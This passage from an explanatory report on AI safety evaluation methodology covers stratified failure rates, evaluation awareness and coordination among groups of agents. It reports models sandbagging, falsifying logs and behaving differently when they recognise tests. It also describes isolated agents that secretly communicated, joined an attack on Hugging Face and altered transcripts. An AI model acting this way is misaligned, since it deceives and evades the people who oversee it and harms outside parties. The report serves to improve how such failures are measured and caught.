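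Reweighting also needs enough cases in the stratum whose share grows. If the evaluator drew 1,000 test cases at random, only about 10 would be risky. The reweighted estimate of 0.59% would have a standard error of about 0.7 points, which is larger than the estimate. Evaluators who expect the shares to move should therefore test more risky cases than a random sample would include. Like the adjustment for miners' work history, reweighting assumes that cases in the same stratum carry the same risk in both settings.

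### New uses, new versions and attackers

People use AI systems differently as the systems improve. To measure how much this matters, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024, and had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply. An AI grader checked the new replies for 19 kinds of bad behaviour, and Sheahan and Carroll compared the results with the rates in ChatGPT's real traffic.

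Predictions based on the old chats were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average. But in six agent-related categories, such as lying about tools or about finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. A few very bad predictions must account for much of that difference, because 95% of all predictions were within a factor of 11. WildChat is mostly short chats with little tool use, so the stratum that matters for these categories was almost untested.

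Developers also change the model and its safeguards, which changes the rates. OpenAI's post *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) compares a version of its o3 model from before safety training with the released version. In a scenario that pressed the model to falsify a log, the share of runs with misaligned actions (actions that go against what its developers want) fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a scenario that tested for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), the share rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The average of the two fell from about 48% to 6%, so a reader who saw only the average would miss that sandbagging had become about six times as common.

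Attackers will look for the stratum with the highest failure rate and send every request there, however rarely ordinary users visit it. In the example above, halving the failure rate on routine uses would reduce the overall rate by a third, while halving it on risky uses would reduce it by only a sixth. A developer who wanted to improve the average would therefore work on the routine uses, which would do nothing to stop an attacker. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 5% chance per attempt has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts. A developer worried about attacks should report the failure rate in the weakest stratum found so far. Once the developer fixes that stratum, attackers will move to the next weakest one.

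Leaked test questions create a stratum that exists only in the test. Suppose 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions were in a model's training data, and the model answers 98% of those correctly but 60% of the others. Its score is 71.4%. Users ask new questions, so the model will answer 60% of theirs correctly. Testing it on new questions of the same kind would reveal the gap. A leak can also affect the model's behaviour, because the model may recognise the test. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses a classification that includes remembering a well-known benchmark, such as GSM8K, as one way a model can work out that it is being tested.

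### How evaluators measure evaluation awareness

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) defines evaluation awareness as the ability to distinguish evaluation from deployment, which is a system's real use after release. Apollo Research's definition in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) also includes adapting behaviour accordingly. The narrower definition is easier to work with because a model can recognise a test without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and found that recognising a test was only weakly linked to behaving differently in it.

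Researchers can measure awareness by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and counting remarks about being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported such remarks from o3. OpenAI later traced them to a stage of training, before any safety training, that rewarded the model for solving hard tasks. During that stage, the model's remarks that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% of runs on alignment tests, although the training included no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests.

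Newer models vary widely in how often they make such remarks. Forkast, a trade publication, reported in July 2026 that Apollo Research found them in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* says that Meta's Muse Spark, assessed in May 2026, had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes that model's rate as significantly higher than in earlier models.

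These rates depend heavily on the test. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over its training. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review posted in June 2026, gives 10% to 15% for the same model on a different set of tests. Comparing two models' rates is therefore useful only if the rates come from the same tests.

Evaluators can also ask a model directly whether a transcript comes from a test. Li and colleagues collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. The area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

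Some of this apparent skill may come from the mix of transcripts. Chats made up 76% of the test transcripts but only 56% of those from real use, and the rest showed agents at work. A dummy judge that labelled every chat a test and every agent transcript real use would therefore get an area of 0.60. The models scored well above that, but it is a better baseline than 0.5. Li and colleagues found a similar distortion from the identity of a conversation's writer. Every model they tested as a judge rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, and the writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in scores for real conversations.

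Asking a model directly probably overstates how often it thinks about tests, because the question itself brings them up. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on what the model would notice unprompted. The bound holds only if the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

A third method uses the model's internal activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, computed a score from the activations of six open models. At each model's best layer, the score separated test questions from real chats with an area under the curve above 0.7. Yet in every model, at least 93.9% of answers to questions from an honesty test showed no written sign of awareness, and the correlation between the score and the written signs was below 0.19. Activations may differ for test questions simply because they are worded differently, so the score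 does not prove that the model has concluded they are tests. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a model is unaware of a test because its answer doesn't mention one. Anthropic also says that its Mythos 5 model does not always put its awareness into words.

### Does awareness change behaviour?

The evidence is mixed on how much models change their behavior when they recognize a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) measures how far models let their own values tilt their answers. When the researchers began each prompt by announcing that it was part of an evaluation, this bias fell greatly in almost all the models they tested. Anthropic instead suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. According to the company's report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions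 from an operator, and other results changed little. Anthropic infers that the model may be more likely to take part in harmful misuse in real use than the tests suggest. Another explanation it offers is that suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case the same suspicion would protect real users.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behavior.

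The purpose a model attributes to a test may explain part of the disagreement. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates a model's remarks that the user is testing its ability to follow instructions from remarks that the user is testing its boundaries. Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often after the first kind of remark. Such effects can cancel out. If the two kinds are equally common and lead to compliance rates of 70% and 30%, the average is 50%. A model that never remarked on being tested and complied half the time would get the same score, so an evaluator who counted all awareness together would find no effect.

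A fall in stated awareness is also hard to interpret. When o3's rate of falsifying logs dropped to 0.7%, the share of runs in that scenario in which it reasoned about oversight and grading fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI does not yet know whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to write such thoughts down. The same doubt applies to the difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

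If a model does behave differently when it recognises a test, "tested" and "used" become two strata, and the evaluator observes only one of them. Let q be the share of cases that the model takes for tests, s its failure rate on those cases, and u its failure rate on the rest. The overall failure rate is

qs + (1 − q)u

Suppose the model recognises 90% of the test cases as tests and never misbehaves on them, but misbehaves in 5% of the others (u = 5%). The evaluator will measure a failure rate of 0.5%. If the model mistakes only 5% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate in use is 4.75%, more than nine times as high. If it recognised every test case, the evaluator would measure zero whatever the value of u, and reweighting could not help because the test cases would contain no information about u.

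Actual values of q can differ this much. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked, classified 5.4% of real traffic and almost 100% of traditional test cases as tests. Without being asked, the model may consider whether it is being tested in a much smaller share of cases.

Estimating u from only the test cases in which the model did not mention being tested can bias the result, because the model may have recognised some of those tests without saying so. The model's own behaviour also determines which cases fall in this stratum, so they may be easier or less suspicious than the rest. In February 2026 Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Heidari and colleagues, Apollo declined because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. Li and colleagues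 recommend publishing a measure of awareness beside the results of a safety test. Readers can then see that a low failure rate is weaker evidence when the model nearly always recognises the test than when it seldom does.

### Agents that influence one another

Agents can break the assumption that cases are independent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a July 2026 security test for which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

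One agent's outcome depended on what the others did. To get information for the group, some agents risked failing their own tasks. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that could be traced to a single coordinating agent.

If an evaluator treated the 1,200 agents as independent cases, the 58% share that joined the attack would have a standard error of 1.4 points. But if the agents' decisions had a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,200 cases would contain about as much information as 10 independent ones, and the standard error would be about 16 points. Even that figure describes only this one group. An evaluator would have to observe many separate groups to learn how often such groups form.

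Contact between agents can also change the failure rate. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting to misbehave. If they are isolated, 1.2 of them will misbehave on average. Now suppose they can communicate, and half the group joins in as soon as one agent starts. There is a 70% chance that at least one will start, so on average about 420 agents will misbehave. An evaluator who tested agents one at a time could measure the individual rate exactly and still underestimate the group's rate by a factor of 350.

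Evaluators who want to know how groups of agents behave therefore have to test groups and count each group as one case. By the rule of three, they would need 300 groups without an incident to show that fewer than 1% of groups have one. At 1,200 agents per group, that would take 360,000 agents. Smaller groups would need fewer agents, but might be too small for a coordinator or a division of labour to emerge. Isolating the agents more securely would also help, though copies of one model can still fail together because they share its weaknesses.

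### Monitoring after release

Medicine relies on monitoring to find what trials miss. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a US database where people report vaccine side effects. These reports helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccines could cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Officials issued a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage for the group most affected, males aged 12 to 17. Such reports can identify a stratum that needs attention, but calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many people in the stratum had no problem.

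For AI systems, tracking each stratum's share of use takes much less work than tracking its failure rate. An operator needs to classify only about 100 conversations from each period to notice that risky uses have grown from 1% to 10% of the total, and nobody has to judge whether the answers were good. Detecting a rise in the failure rate on routine uses from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 graded conversations from each period. An operator can therefore track the shares every day, use them to reweight the old results, and grade only strata that are growing or especially dangerous. A category for conversations that fit none of the existing strata would reveal new uses.

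Monitoring finds failures only after they happen, which is too late if one failure could kill many people. Monitoring also depends on accurate records, and METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although the changes it saw were small. Companies seldom let outsiders see private conversations, so outside evaluators usually have to trust the shares and rates that companies report.

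### Replaying real conversations

Before release, a developer can look for changed rates by replaying real conversations, as OpenAI did in the simulations described in the previous section. This also reduces evaluation awareness. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real traffic.

Williams and colleagues warn that replaying old conversations may never test a new model's new abilities. OpenAI found that using the most recent conversations may reduce the error from changes in what users ask, so a replay also goes out of date.

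Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and websites that have changed since the original session. OpenAI used a second language model to imitate the agents' tools. When that model had extra information, such as the original files, its simulated sessions passed for real ones in 49.5% of comparisons, up from 11.6%. A perfect imitation would score 50%. However, replaying one session at a time would not show what many agents do when they can communicate.

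Outsiders can use public conversations such as WildChat, but Sheahan and Carroll found that this produces large errors for agents. Another problem arises if another company's model wrote the earlier replies. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine messages at the end of such conversations, but whether the result looked like real use still depended partly on which model wrote the original replies.

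### Rolling baselines and expiry dates

With a rolling baseline, an operator compares each new result with the average of recent ones. For instance, the operator might raise an alarm if a stratum's failure rate in one week is at least 50% above its average for the previous four weeks. This catches a sudden change, such as one caused by a faulty update, but misses a slow one. If the failure rate grew by 5% a week, it would always be about 13% above the four-week average and would never trigger the alarm, although after a year it would be more than 12 times as high as at the start. Operators should therefore also compare each stratum's failure rate with a fixed baseline, such as its rate at release.

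An evaluator can also state when each result expires. Weidinger and colleagues write that developers of fixed benchmarks expect them to become much less useful or obsolete within a few months. It is better to name the events that end a result's validity, such as a new version of the model, a change in its safeguards, access to a new tool, or publication of the test questions. A calendar date is easy to understand, but an update may make the result worthless long before that date.

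The evaluator can calculate in advance how far the shares can change before the result expires. In the example at the start of this section, the overall failure rate is 0.1% plus 0.049 percentage points for every 1% of uses that are risky. If the operator can tolerate a failure rate of 0.3%, twice the original, the result expires when risky uses exceed about 4% of the total. If the operator can tolerate only 0.2%, the result expires at about 2%.

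Testing is expensive when results expire often. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones. An evaluator who can't afford to repeat every test after each update could retest the most dangerous strata every time and the others in rotation, as long as the report gives the date and model version for each stratum's score.
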